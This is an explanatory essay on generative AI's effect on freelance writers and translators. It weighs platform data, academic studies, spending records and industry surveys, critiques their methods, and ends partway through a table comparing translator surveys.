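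Siddiq and Zhang argue that AI-written text can't be the whole explanation, because credentials and reputation lost as much value as self-presentation, and a freelancer can't easily change her degree or her clients' ratings. But if those declines mostly reflect lower demand for whole occupations, they are weak evidence about which explanation is right. Freelancers also write their own employment histories and portfolio descriptions, so AI can improve those too. The study has no data on cover letters.

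Comparing fields doesn't cancel out the effect of AI-written application letters, because the effect differs by field. A copywriter's letter, unlike a video editor's, is also a sample of her work. Clients who hire writers therefore lose more information when applicants use ChatGPT, and the loss is largest in the fields where Siddiq and Zhang found the largest changes. The data can't separate the two explanations for the changes in writing.

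### Job posts in 2025 and 2026

Contract data include little information about jobs that clients never advertised. More recent counts of job posts come from companies, not academic studies, and several reach English-speaking readers only second-hand. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, compiles many of them. It cites Vollna, a data firm that tracked more than 2.2 million Upwork posts in 2025. Posts fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, including by 32 percent in writing, 27 percent in IT and networking, and 20 percent in translation.

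Writing posts were therefore still falling quickly in the third year after ChatGPT. But the Vollna figures are raw declines with no control group. Writing posts fell by 32 percent and IT and networking posts by 27 percent, so writing fell by only about 7 percent relative to IT (0.68 / 0.73 ≈ 0.93). Translation fell by less than IT did. AI may have begun to replace freelancers in nearly every category by 2025, leaving no unaffected field to compare with writing. In that case, 7 percent would be far too small an estimate of AI's effect on writing. Clients may also have been leaving Upwork for reasons unrelated to AI, such as fees or competition from other sites, which would make 32 percent too large an estimate.

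On Upwork's earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, management said that AI was clearly reducing client activity on contracts worth $500 or less, according to 虎嗅网. This fits the fall in short jobs that Teutloff and colleagues found after ChatGPT's release. Upwork has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem to its investors, though AI is a more flattering explanation for lost business than poor service or high fees.

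Fiverr's results show a similar split. In the second quarter of 2026, the number of people who had bought something on the site in the previous year was down 21.9 percent from a year earlier, while the number of clients with projects above $1,000 was up 13 percent. These figures cover all kinds of work, so they don't show whether any of the larger projects went to writers.

Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* (June 2025) is more optimistic, describing substitution as "real, but limited and transitional." It says that AI was still replacing the lowest-value jobs in content writing and marketing copywriting, and that the affected categories account for a very small share of spending on the platform. The size of that share matters to Upwork's shareholders, but it may be a copywriter's whole market. "Transitional" is a forecast, and the falls in Vollna's count and in Siddiq and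 Zhang's data continued after the report came out.

Other company figures seem to contradict the decline. Upwork reported 15 percent growth in content writing in August 2025. The next month, Upwork (2025) reported growth of 29 percent in translation and localization and 12 percent in marketing copywriting. These figures come from monthly hiring reports that highlight a few growing categories, so they are a selective sample. They could still be accurate, because spending can rise while job posts fall if clients publish fewer but larger jobs, and a single month can show growth during a year of decline. The August report also listed 162 percent growth in language tutoring and interpretation. Siddiq and Zhang give this category the same exposure score as translation, although helping a client practice spoken Spanish is quite a different service from translating a contract.

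Beginners seem to be losing the most. Vollna data reported by 虎嗅网 show that clients marked nearly 15 percent of Upwork posts as entry-level in 2024 and less than 9 percent in 2025. In the first half of 2026, entry-level posts fell by another 29.3 percent, from 106,485 to 75,268, while posts across the whole market fell by 19.1 percent. In 2023, by contrast, Teutloff and colleagues found that posts for novices in substitutable work had fallen slightly less than posts for veterans, though the difference could have been due to chance. The new figures cover all categories of work and depend on how clients label their posts.

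Clients have also offered less to experienced freelancers. For posts that asked for an expert in writing, design or marketing, the median of the highest hourly rate offered was about $5 lower in 2025 than in 2024. This is direct but modest support for the idea that clients are paying less for skill, though the rates that experts accepted may have changed by more or less than the offers.

There is little evidence from outside the big English-language platforms. Ионина (2026), in *Злоба пера*, an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, describes a study by the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, which found that freelancers who work with text had become less active, with no comparable fall in marketing or programming. The comparison with marketing helps test whether cuts to companies' marketing budgets explain the early losses on English-language sites, because such cuts should have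 reduced work for marketing freelancers too. But less activity among freelancers could mean either that clients offered less work or that writers left for other jobs.

### Projects that involve AI

Some clients hire freelancers specifically to work with AI. On November 10, 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study of freelance work, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*. OpenAI reports that demand for freelancers is changing, that clients are combining skills in new ways, and that they budget more for projects involving AI. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), an article for Indian freelancers, gives the main figures, which cover posts up to April 2026 and compare jobs in the same subcategory and month:

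| AI-related posts compared with other posts | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Budget for fixed-price jobs | +52% |
| Hourly rate offered (midpoint of the range) | +1.5% |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days of an hourly contract | +41% |

Most of the extra money evidently pays for extra hours. On the hourly jobs, 41 percent more hours at a 1.5 percent higher rate would bring in about 43 percent more. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from job posts and the hours from contracts.

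Upwork reported in June 2025 that freelancers doing AI-related work earned over 40 percent more per hour than others. That comparison mixed all kinds of work, and AI projects are concentrated in software, where pay is high anyway. This probably accounts for most of the gap between the 40 percent and the 1.5 percent hourly figure above, so a copywriter is unlikely to earn 40 percent more just by adding AI to her profile.

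OpenAI and Upwork both have an interest in finding that AI makes projects larger. OpenAI sells the technology that may be replacing freelancers, and Upwork earns its income from the projects that clients still post. Their figures deserve consideration, since they come from records that outside researchers can't easily get. But comparing AI-related posts with other posts can't detect substitution, because clients who use ChatGPT instead of hiring a freelancer don't post a job. The differences are also only associations, and clients with large projects may be more likely to mention AI.

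AI work can grow while pay per job falls. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent from a year earlier, while the average contract paid 13 percent less, according to 虎嗅网. Total spending therefore rose by about 65 percent. Upwork also reported that the volume of what it calls AI-augmented professional services rose by 72 percent and income from them by 22 percent, which implies about 29 percent less income per unit of work.

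Upwork's example of a freelancer who benefits from AI is Marcus Grimm, who has worked in marketing automation for more than 20 years. With AI, he went from about four clients to eight and from ten hours a week per client to five. He also charges some new clients 20 percent more. This is a favorable case of augmentation, since his working week stayed at about 40 hours. But unless AI brought new clients into the market, the four he added might otherwise have hired someone else.

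Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, used Freelancer.com's data interface to collect 1.8 million posts from January 2022 to April 2024. Of those published after ChatGPT's release, 1.7 percent mentioned that the job involved generative AI. The median minimum budget for these jobs was 42 percent higher than for other posts, but they attracted 1.88 times as many bids. If each job went to one person, a freelancer who bid on one of these would have had about half the usual chance of winning it.

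Zhu and colleagues also count AI-related posts, which rose from about 15 a day to 29 after ChatGPT's release. They estimate that the release led to about 750 more of these posts a day, which can't be close to the true increase. Their difference-in-differences regression compares the rise with the change in all other posts, which fell by more than 700 a day, and attributes the whole difference to growth in AI work. This assumes that a category with 15 posts a day would otherwise have lost as many posts as one with more than 2,000.

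In the same data, about 50 other posts disappeared for every additional AI-related post, so new AI work replaced little of the work that was lost. Total posts on Freelancer.com fell 28 percent, from roughly 2,600 a day to 1,900. The figures cover every kind of work and there is no control group, so ChatGPT may have caused only part of the decline. Clients tagged 14 percent of the AI-related posts as writing, or four or five a day on the whole site. Among the posts that involved ChatGPT, about half were for building it into software and about a quarter were for using it to produce content of the kind people write.

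Freelancer.com may also be the unnamed platform in the studies by Demirci and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, since it had similar numbers of monthly posts and skill tags. If it is, its decline isn't evidence of a fall on another platform, though it does show that the total was still low in early 2024.

### Paid work correcting AI text

AI also creates work for people who repair what it produces. In August 2026, Upwork reported that posts for this work had risen by 70 percent in a year, according to 虎嗅网. They had increased about eightfold since 2023 in both software and design. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) cites a higher figure from the *Guardian*. The two figures may count some of the same listings, because such listings often come from the same few platforms.

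In September 2025, Upwork reported growth in translation and copywriting. It attributed both increases to businesses correcting "workslop," its word for poor AI output that looks finished. Translators have long corrected machine translations, but clients who hire translators or copywriters don't necessarily want them to correct AI text. The growth figures alone don't show how much of the new work was correction.

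Growth rates also don't show volume. A category grows by 70 percent whether it goes from 100 posts to 170 or from 10,000 to 17,000. The eightfold increases are for software and design and start from 2023, when few clients had much AI output to repair. For writing, the best check on volume is Vollna's count, which includes any correction jobs that clients posted under writing in 2025 and still fell by 32 percent. If correction work was growing that year, it replaced only part of the lost work.

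Pay is even harder to determine. Southern notes freelancers' complaints that clients offer too little for correction jobs, but complaints don't show what the typical job pays. Clients may assume that correcting a draft takes much less time than writing one, but it may not if the draft contains invented facts, because the writer has to check every claim before fixing the sentences.

In the kettle shop example, the copywriter's hourly pay depends on how long each correction takes. She used to earn $100 for a page that took four hours, or $25 an hour. If she corrects an AI draft for $30 in one hour, her hourly pay rises to $30, but she needs more than three corrections to replace the income from one page. If the correction takes two hours, she earns $15 an hour. According to Upwork, employees spend an average of two hours dealing with each case of workslop. The writer bears the risk of a bad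 draft on a fixed-price job, while the client bears it on an hourly contract.

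## Translators, from Google Translate to ChatGPT

Translators were correcting machine output long before the term "workslop" existed. The Oxford economist Frey traces the history of machine translation in *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*. It runs from a 1954 experiment on an IBM computer, through a skeptical 1966 report that led to funding cuts, to Babel Fish, a free online service that opened in 1997. Google Translate followed in 2006 and became a phone app in 2010. Its quality jumped in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, so the record of what happens after a machine can do usable work is much longer for translation than for copywriting.

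### Google's neural system and freelance translators

Google Translate originally split a sentence into short phrases, translated them using statistics from existing translations, and assembled the results. In 2016 Google began switching to a neural network that processes the whole sentence. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a test in which people fluent in both languages rated translations of the same sentences by the old system, the new one and a human. On major language pairs, the new system closed more than 60 percent of the gap in ratings between the old system and the human.

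The test used 500 single sentences per language pair, taken from Wikipedia and news sites. The raters didn't always fully understand the sentences, and scores varied widely even for the human translations. The test is good evidence about plain informative prose in 2016 but much weaker evidence about contracts or advertisements.

In *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal studied how Google Translate's switch to a neural system, and later ChatGPT, affected freelancers. They used records of individual transactions on a large online labor platform, from 2016 to 2017 for Google's system and from 2022 to 2023 for ChatGPT. Google switched languages in batches, so those not yet switched could serve as a comparison group. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, an early version of the research, found that transactions dropped considerably for languages the new system covered.

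A later working paper, *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, reports that transactions fell both across the market and for individual translators, so the losses weren't just a result of more translators sharing the same work.

The researchers also separated regular translation from transcreation, which means rewriting a text so that it has the same effect in another culture. Translating a shop's returns policy is regular translation, and adapting its slogan so that it is funny in Japanese is transcreation. Google's neural system reduced regular translation and had no detectable effect on transcreation. ChatGPT reduced both by similar amounts, and the declines were substantially larger than those after 2016.

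There may have been too few transcreation jobs to detect a small fall after 2016. Still, a translator who moved into slogans because of the 2017 data would have had about five good years. Yilmaz and colleagues conclude that evidence about which work survived one generation of AI doesn't carry over easily to the next.

### Places that used Google Translate more

Llanos-Paredes and Frey (2025) compared translator employment across 695 local labor markets in the United States after 2010, using local interest in Google Translate as a measure of its use. Translator employment grew more slowly where use grew more. Coconote, a site of lecture summaries, gives the main estimate as a 0.7 percentage point drop in employment growth for each 1 percent increase in use. Frey estimates that the country gained about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than it otherwise would have.

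A simple comparison of cities could understate or overstate Google Translate's effect on translators' jobs. A city with many new immigrants may search for Google Translate more and also hire more interpreters, which would hide a loss. A city that can't find enough translators may turn to the software instead, which would exaggerate a loss. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people use the software but has no other connection to translators' jobs. The negative relationship held, and it also passed placebo regressions, which repeat the analysis where machine translation shouldn't matter.

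Comparing places works better for interpreting than for translation. A hospital in Ohio needs an interpreter nearby or on a call, but it can email a leaflet to a translator in Oregon, so the use of Google Translate in Ohio can affect employment in Oregon. The comparison also misses any effect that was equal across the country. The 28,000 figure is scaled up from local differences and is subject to both problems, so it is better treated as a rough estimate than as a count.

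The same research covers people who use a second language in another job, such as customer service. Where machine translation use was high, employers advertised fewer jobs requiring Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German. The declines were smaller in IT and engineering.

### Translators and web developers on one platform

Qiao and colleagues studied the next shock, ChatGPT, by comparing translators and web developers with freelancers in construction design. They don't name the platform, but its twelve categories have the same names as Upwork's, so it is probably Upwork. Their data cover May to October 2022 and January to October 2023. They left out November and December 2022 to avoid the holidays and any reaction ahead of the release.

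They matched each translator with a construction designer who had similar experience, prices, ratings and numbers of jobs. This left 2,276 people, about half of them translators. These translators made up only about a fifth of the active translators in the data, and they charged more per job than average. The researchers did the same for web developers, and also tried two other methods. One allowed each market its own trend. The other, synthetic control, compared each group with a weighted mix of construction designers whose combined earlier work had followed the same path.

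| Method | Translators' jobs | Translators' earnings | Developers' jobs | Developers' earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching | −9.0% | −29.7% | +6.4% | +66.5% |
| Matching, with separate trends | −6.2% | −24.2% | +4.3% | +46.5% |
| Synthetic control | −5.4% | −15.5% | +3.9% | +23.1% |

The direction of the effect never changes, but the size of the earnings effect depends heavily on the method. It is also hard to interpret as a percentage, because Qiao and colleagues took logarithms of monthly earnings in data with many months without work. The typical job for a matched translator paid about $275. Going from that to nothing lowers the logarithm by about 5.6, far more than any plausible cut in rates would. The share of translators' jobs that were translation, which counts as zero in a month without work, fell by 5.7 points. Multiplying 5.6 by 0.057 gives 0.32, which is nearly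 all of the 0.35 drop in the logarithm that corresponds to the reported 29.7 percent. The earnings result therefore mostly reflects translators going a month without a translation job more often, and it provides little evidence about what they charged.

Translators' losses grew from about 7 percent of jobs in January 2023 to about 12 percent by September and October. Translators who had done more than the median number of jobs before ChatGPT lost more than the others, but busier people always show larger falls on this kind of measure.

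Qiao and colleagues also analyzed eleven more markets. In professional and business writing, jobs per freelancer fell by 8 percent, about as much as in translation. In these markets they could count every filled job, and the weekly total for writing fell by 24 percent relative to construction design. They couldn't do the same for translation because the platform limited data collection.

Using construction design as the control group is a problem. Ten of the thirteen markets gained work relative to it, and photography gained the most, at 24 percent. ChatGPT did little for photographers in 2023, so construction designers may have been losing work for another reason, such as higher interest rates slowing building.

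Measured against the median of the thirteen markets, translators lost about 17 percent of their jobs, and web developers lost about 3 percent instead of gaining 6. This comparison is crude because each market has its own matched designers, but it would reconcile Qiao and colleagues' results with the studies that found a fall in software job posts. The loss for translators is fairly secure, unlike the gain for web developers.

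### The inflection point

Qiao and colleagues explain the opposite results with a single model. A share *a* of the tasks in a job can be done by AI, and *a* rises as AI improves. This has two effects:

- The worker's cost per job falls from *c* to (1 − *a*)*c*.
- More clients do the work themselves, so the highest price that anyone will pay a person, S(*a*), falls. It falls slowly at first and then faster, because adoption speeds up as the technology matures.

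Suppose *n* identical freelancers compete, and each extra job on the market lowers the price by *b*. Each of them then does

q = [S(a) − (1 − a)c] / [b(n + 1)]

jobs. A small improvement in AI raises q as long as it saves the worker more than it takes off the price clients will pay. Beyond some level of *a*, the inflection point, every improvement costs workers jobs and profit.

An invented example has nine freelancers, *c* = 60, *b* = 1 and S(*a*) = 100 − 60*a*²:

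| Share of tasks AI can do | Jobs per freelancer | Price per job | Income per freelancer | Profit per freelancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.0 | 64 | 256 | 16 |
| 25% | 5.1 | 50 | 257 | 26 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 36 | 195 | 30 |
| 75% | 5.1 | 20 | 103 | 26 |

The inflection point is at 50 percent, but income starts falling well before it because competition leads workers to pass the savings on to clients. A fall in earnings therefore doesn't show that an occupation has passed the point, and the number of jobs is the better test.

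Translators lost jobs and web developers gained them, which fits the model if translation had passed its inflection point and web development hadn't. But it fits equally well with a simpler theory, that AI permanently replaces translators and permanently helps programmers. The model describes how one occupation changes over time, which can't be tested by observing two occupations once. Qiao and colleagues also have no separate measure of *a*. They infer from an occupation's loss of work that it has passed its inflection point, so either gains or losses would have fit the model.

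They do offer a stronger test, using the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 as a second improvement. If the model is right, no market should lose work after the first release and gain work after the second. None of the thirteen did, but only three lost work after the first release (translation, business writing, and language tutoring and interpretation), so only those three could have contradicted the model. If each had independently had an even chance of gaining or losing work after GPT-4, all three would have lost work again one time in eight.

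Four other markets (information security, financial planning, online community management and corporate law) gained at first and then slipped, the reversal the model describes. None of these declines is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Only paying subscribers could use GPT-4 in ChatGPT that year, so changes after March may partly reflect more clients discovering the free version.

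The longer history of translation is a better place to look for the "honeymoon" before the inflection point, when better machines bring translators extra work, but it is hard to find one there. After Google's neural system arrived, regular translation fell on the platform that Yilmaz and colleagues studied. After 2010, translator employment grew more slowly in places that used Google Translate more. If there was a honeymoon, it probably came before either dataset begins.

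Qiao, Rui and Xiong keep the conjecture in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), the journal version of their paper. In the earlier version, they acknowledged that they couldn't yet use it to locate any occupation's inflection point, so translators and programmers can't use it to plan.

### Official counts

The latest US figures, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, show 73,900 jobs in 2025 and a projected 75,400 in 2035, a rise of 2 percent, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. The Bureau expects about 6,000 openings a year, mostly to replace people who leave.

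The trade news site Slator reported the Bureau's count of 68,200 translators and interpreters for 2016 and its forecast of 80,300 by 2026. The count reached 78,300 in 2023, above a straight line between those two numbers. The projection looked accurate at that point, although Google's neural system had been running for seven years. The count then fell to about 75,300 in 2024, according to Bureau data cited by Maryland ODHH, a state agency for deaf and hard of hearing people, and to 73,900 in 2025. If the new projection is right, the United States will have fewer translators and interpreters in 2035 than it had in 2023.

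Nearly all of the recent fall in jobs was among the self-employed. According to Slator, they held about 25,000 jobs in 2023 (32 percent of the total) and about 20,700 in 2025 (28 percent), while the number of employees was about 53,200 in both years. The figures come from separate releases with rounded shares, so the exact split is uncertain, but the pattern is consistent with the losses on freelance platforms.

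The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) is bleaker. It reports that growth in the number of US translators and interpreters nearly stopped around 2010, that the number has fallen markedly over the past five years, and that their share of employment is almost 20 percent below its peak. Its data cover only employees, so they aren't directly comparable with the Bureau's total. If the decline began five years ago, it started before ChatGPT.

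The sources also differ on pay. The Financial Times says that typical translators now earn less than the average for the economy. The Bureau's median for employed translators and interpreters was $60,170 in 2025, 18 percent above the median for all workers. Both can be true if the newspaper used a mean for the economy, because high earners pull a mean above the median. The trend is clearer, since the median for translators and interpreters rose by 0.4 percent between 2024 and 2025, while the median for all workers rose by 3 percent.

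For other countries, the best comparison covers the years around Google Translate's switch to neural translation. *Not lost in translation*, an OECD working paper, tracked online job adverts for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Lightcast, which supplied the data, describes little overall change in its summary, *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals*. Adverts grew notably in the United States and Canada between 2018 and 2019, while in the United Kingdom they fell considerably between 2016 and 2017 and then stabilized. Freelance transactions on the platform studied by Yilmaz and colleagues were falling in the same years, an effect that adverts for staff alone would not have shown.

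### How jobs can last while rates fall

Post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft, partly explains why translators are unhappy even though employment is steady. Many agencies now pay freelancers to do this work, and those freelancers still count as translators. One who translates TV subtitles from English into Czech told the Financial Times that a big agency used to pay $5 per minute of video and now pays $1.50. Another said that agencies for legal, financial and academic texts had cut their rates per word by about half.

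To earn the same per hour, the subtitler would have to work 3.3 times as fast and the other translator twice as fast. In Merali's trial, translators using a language model took 31 percent less time, making them about 1.45 times as fast. At that speed, the subtitler's hourly pay would fall by more than half and the other translator's by about 27 percent. Post-editing on real jobs may be slower or faster than in the trial. One translator of Chinese told the newspaper that post-editing is two or three times harder than translating from scratch, because he has to check the machine's text against the original line by line.

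Growth in volume can keep translators employed even as their pay falls. Suppose an agency buys 100,000 words a month at 10 cents each. It then switches to post-editing at 5 cents a word, its translators work 1.45 times as fast, and lower prices bring in 45 percent more text. The translators work the same hours as before, so a count of jobs shows no change, but the agency pays them $7,250 a month instead of $10,000.

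Spending alone doesn't show how much translation volume grew. Frey reports that the US industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. That is a 10 percent increase, while consumer prices rose by about 18 percent, so spending fell after inflation unless the figures are already adjusted for it. If the price per word fell faster than spending, clients were buying more words, and agencies may have kept some of the saving.

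Much of the new translation involves no human translator. After eBay improved its automatic translation in 2014, trade between the countries that could use it rose by 10.9 percent, according to MIT News. Few sellers would have paid a translator for a listing of a secondhand camera lens, so the extra trade took little work from translators and created little for them.

The official count also includes interpreters, who work with speech and sign language. Schools, hospitals and government offices, where interpreting is common, account for more than a quarter of the jobs, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects video calls to increase demand for sign language interpreters. Growth in interpreting can hide a decline in written translation. The Bureau doesn't publish separate figures for the two, but as a hypothetical example, if half of the 78,300 people in 2023 were interpreters and their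 number had since grown by 5 percent, the number of translators would have fallen by about 16 percent, while the total fell by 6 percent. Part-time work is common in both occupations, so people can also lose hours and still be counted.

Some translation is harder to automate. *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* (Slow Boring, 2023) describes a legal translator who has to know both American and Spanish law to choose the right meaning of a term, and a video game translator who plays an unreleased game to find out what a two-word label refers to. Literary translators often work with the author. US immigration authorities require a translator to certify that translations of foreign documents are complete and accurate, so a person has to be involved, though that person can still start from a machine's draft. The cuts in rates for legal texts suggest that specialist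 knowledge has protected translators' jobs better than their pay.

### How long the losses took

How soon translators lost work after machine translation became capable depends on which translators are counted. On the freelance platform, transactions fell within about a year of Google's switch in 2016. The national count was 15 percent higher in 2023 than in 2016 and fell only after that. In the Financial Times' figures, the decline began around 2021, still about five years after the switch.

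Neither date shows how long neural translation alone would have taken to shrink the profession, because the software kept improving after 2016, and both the pandemic and ChatGPT arrived before the total clearly fell. Llanos-Paredes and Frey's results suggest that machine translation had been preventing new jobs since about 2010, so one could also argue that the losses began before machine translation was good.

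ChatGPT reduced demand for translators faster than Google Translate did, at least among freelancers. The number of new translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost 50 percent in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to Online Labour Index data cited by the Financial Times. That figure has no control group, but Qiao and colleagues found a significant relative loss for translators as early as January 2023. Clients who already used machine translation had less to learn about using ChatGPT than clients who had never used software to write text.

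Translation may also be unusually easy to automate. The client supplies the source text, which contains most of what the translator needs, while a copywriter's brief often leaves out necessary facts. Translators had also long used software that splits documents into segments and suggests earlier translations, so agencies could add machine drafts to their existing process. Jobs without these features could disappear more slowly, or their pay could fall less.

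Post-editing may turn out to be temporary. The Financial Times reports that more companies are starting to skip the human check because they are increasingly satisfied with machine translations.

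## What companies spend and what firms and writers report

When a client stops hiring writers through a platform, the platform's records look the same whether the client has switched to ChatGPT, hired a staff writer or given up its blog. The client's payments can help distinguish these cases because they show what it bought instead.

### Payments to freelancers and to AI companies

The US company Ramp provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, so it has records of what its customers buy. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Ryan Stevens, Ramp's director of applied science, tracked customers' spending from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. He counted payments to seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork, Fiverr and Toptal, and to two AI providers, OpenAI and Anthropic. His sample contains firms that were already active on Ramp in 2021 and paid a marketplace in each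 of the first two quarters of 2022.

The share of these firms' spending that went to the freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to the AI providers rose from zero to 2.85 percent. For a firm that spends $1 million a quarter, that would mean a drop from $6,600 to $1,400 for freelancers and a rise from nothing to $28,500 for AI. More than half of the firms that paid a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 paid none three years later.

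These totals don't show that AI replaced the freelancers. The AI share grew more than five times as much as the marketplace share fell, so most of the AI money must have come from outside the marketplaces. Dollar spending on marketplaces didn't start falling steadily until the third quarter of 2024, long after job posts for writing had dropped on the platforms. Until then, the marketplace share probably fell in large part because the firms' other spending grew.

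To get closer to cause and effect, Stevens used a version of difference-in-differences without a separate control group. He sorted the firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022, expecting the firms that relied most on freelancers to gain the most from AI. The marketplaces' share of spending fell 15 percentage points more in the top group than in the bottom group, and the AI share rose 0.8 points more. He estimates that each dollar cut from freelancers came with $0.03 of extra AI spending in the top group and $0.30 in the next group, and he thinks the true figure lies between the two.

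Stevens concludes that AI makes this work 20 to 25 times cheaper, but his own numbers give a wider range, from about 19 to 33 times. The high end comes from his figure of $0.03 per dollar, and the low end comes from dividing 0.8 by 15, which gives about $0.05.

The ratio also leaves out most of the cost of replacing a writer. Suppose the kettle shop owner used to buy ten product pages a month for $1,000 and now writes them with a $20 ChatGPT subscription. She spends $0.02 on AI for each dollar she cut. But if each page also takes $20 worth of her time, the ten pages cost her $220, or $0.22 per dollar cut. Stevens acknowledges that he can't see the cost of engineers and infrastructure. He also left out AI from Google, Microsoft and Meta because he couldn't identify those payments reliably.

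A more serious problem is that he ranked firms by their freelance spending in a single quarter, which exaggerates the later drop in the top group. A shop that hired freelancers to relaunch its website in spring 2022 and needed few of them afterward would rank near the top that quarter, and its freelance spending would then fall sharply even if AI had no effect. Firms that spent little that spring had less room to cut. The finding that more than half of the firms stopped paying marketplaces has the same weakness, because some would have stopped within three years anyway. The records don't go back far enough to show how many normally do.

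Spending in the top group was also significantly higher in late 2021 than in early 2022, so it may have been falling before ChatGPT was released. Stevens acknowledges this but says the later drop was much larger and lasted longer. It is also unclear which firms are in the top group. The paper calls it a quartile but also describes it as firms that made at least 75 percent of their payments to freelance marketplaces, which few ordinary businesses would do.

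Stevens also counts only payments made through marketplaces, so a client that began paying its Upwork copywriter by bank transfer would appear to have cut freelancers. The payments don't show what the freelancers did, so the lost work could have been writing, design or programming.

Ramp's customers aren't typical firms either. The sample leaves out businesses that failed before 2025 and any that started using freelancers after early 2022. Ramp also sells software that helps companies control their spending, so it has a commercial interest in finding that AI saves them money. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, repeats the claims about cost savings and lost clients in a public summary, *AI's first substitution*, without mentioning the possible earlier decline. He also writes that AI will create more roles than it destroys, which the study doesn't test.

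### Firms that buy AI and their headcounts

A company that drops its freelancers might still hire a staff writer. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), Kharazian, Simon and Stevens linked Ramp's payment records for 21,559 US firms to headcounts that the data company Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. They counted a firm as an AI adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and compared it with firms that adopted later.

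The third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee had 10.2 percent more staff, on average, over the two years after they started. The other two thirds had no significant change. Among the heavy spenders, marketing staff, a category that includes many people who don't write, grew by about 6 percent. That estimate is only marginally significant, and the two groups' marketing headcounts already differed in three of the eleven months tested before adoption.

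The growth is too large for AI to be a convincing cause. The average heavy spender had 27 employees and spent about $34 a month on AI for each of them, or roughly $11,000 a year in total. Growth of 10.2 percent means almost three more people, who would cost about $340,000 a year at these firms' average salary. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the same objection. A simpler explanation is that firms buy AI when they are about to expand, for example after raising money. About a third of the adopters had venture capital backing, compared with a tenth of the firms that never adopted AI. Comparing early adopters with later ones removes some of this difference, but it does not correct for firms adopting AI just as they start to grow.

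### What firms say in surveys

Surveys can reach firms that Ramp doesn't serve, but their results differ even on how many firms use AI. Among the surveys Kharazian and colleagues compare, one by the US Census Bureau found that 17 to 20 percent of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives found that about 78 percent did in November 2025.

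Much of the gap comes from which firms answer the surveys and how their answers are weighted. In the Census survey, a two-person café counts as much as a bank. When the Census researchers weighted firms by number of employees, the share using AI rose from 18 to 32 percent. The wording matters too. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, so a firm that used ChatGPT for its advertisements might reasonably have answered no. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives and found that more than half of the firms had invested in AI, though many smaller ones were only beginning. A yes to any of these questions could mean that a firm had replaced its copywriters or that its accountants used a chatbot.

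ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) covers 179 translation companies, along with freelancers, students, university staff and the translation departments of other organizations. Industry associations and the European Commission run it as an open survey, so it has no response rate. Half of the companies said that their revenue fell in 2024, by 19 percent on average, and 18 percent said that it rose, by 16 percent on average. If revenue at the rest was flat, the average company's revenue fell by about 7 percent. Staff numbers fell at 39 percent of companies and rose at 11 percent. Most of the companies (77 percent) blamed structural change in the industry, mainly the rapid adoption of language technology, and 14 percent expected business to return to normal.

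Of the companies that took part in the survey, 88 percent had revenue below €5 million. Slator's index of larger companies showed flat growth in the same period. Some of the lost business may have moved to large agencies, which could use machine translation on a larger scale.

ELIS also shows that firms' forecasts deserve little weight. In the 2024 survey, the share of companies that expected to grow was 31 percentage points higher than the share that expected to shrink. A year later, the share that had shrunk was 32 points higher than the share that had grown. Companies' impressions of the past can be unreliable too. They reported falling profitability in 2024, but the gross margins they gave for translation stayed at 38 percent. Managers may also prefer to blame AI for job cuts they made because they lost a client, and researchers can't determine from a survey whether they do.

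In January 2026, the French division of Harlequin, which publishes romance novels, stopped using many of its translators, according to Publishers Weekly's *PEN America Finds Literary Translators Underpaid, Underappreciated*. The article gives this as an example of AI's effect on the profession. One publisher's decision is little evidence of how often others are doing the same.

It's also unclear how often clients regret such decisions. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, asked translators whether clients had come back after an unsuccessful experience with AI. The answers were mixed, and many translators weren't sure. Clients satisfied with AI have no reason to tell their former translator, so translators are more likely to hear from the disappointed ones.

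### Surveys of translators and authors

Surveys of translators cover work for publishers, agencies and regular clients, most of which never appears on a freelance platform. The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, ran one of the earliest about generative AI. Its 787 respondents also included novelists, journalists and poets, according to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*, and the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) gives the details of its distribution. ITI's *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability* (2026) summarizes a later survey of members of Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting, led by Akiko Sakamoto of Kansai University. The table sets these two beside the European and Quebec surveys:

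| Survey | Who could take part | Responses | Main figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Society of Authors, January 2024 | 12,500 members, plus other authors | 787 (at most 6%) | 36% of translators had lost work to generative AI |
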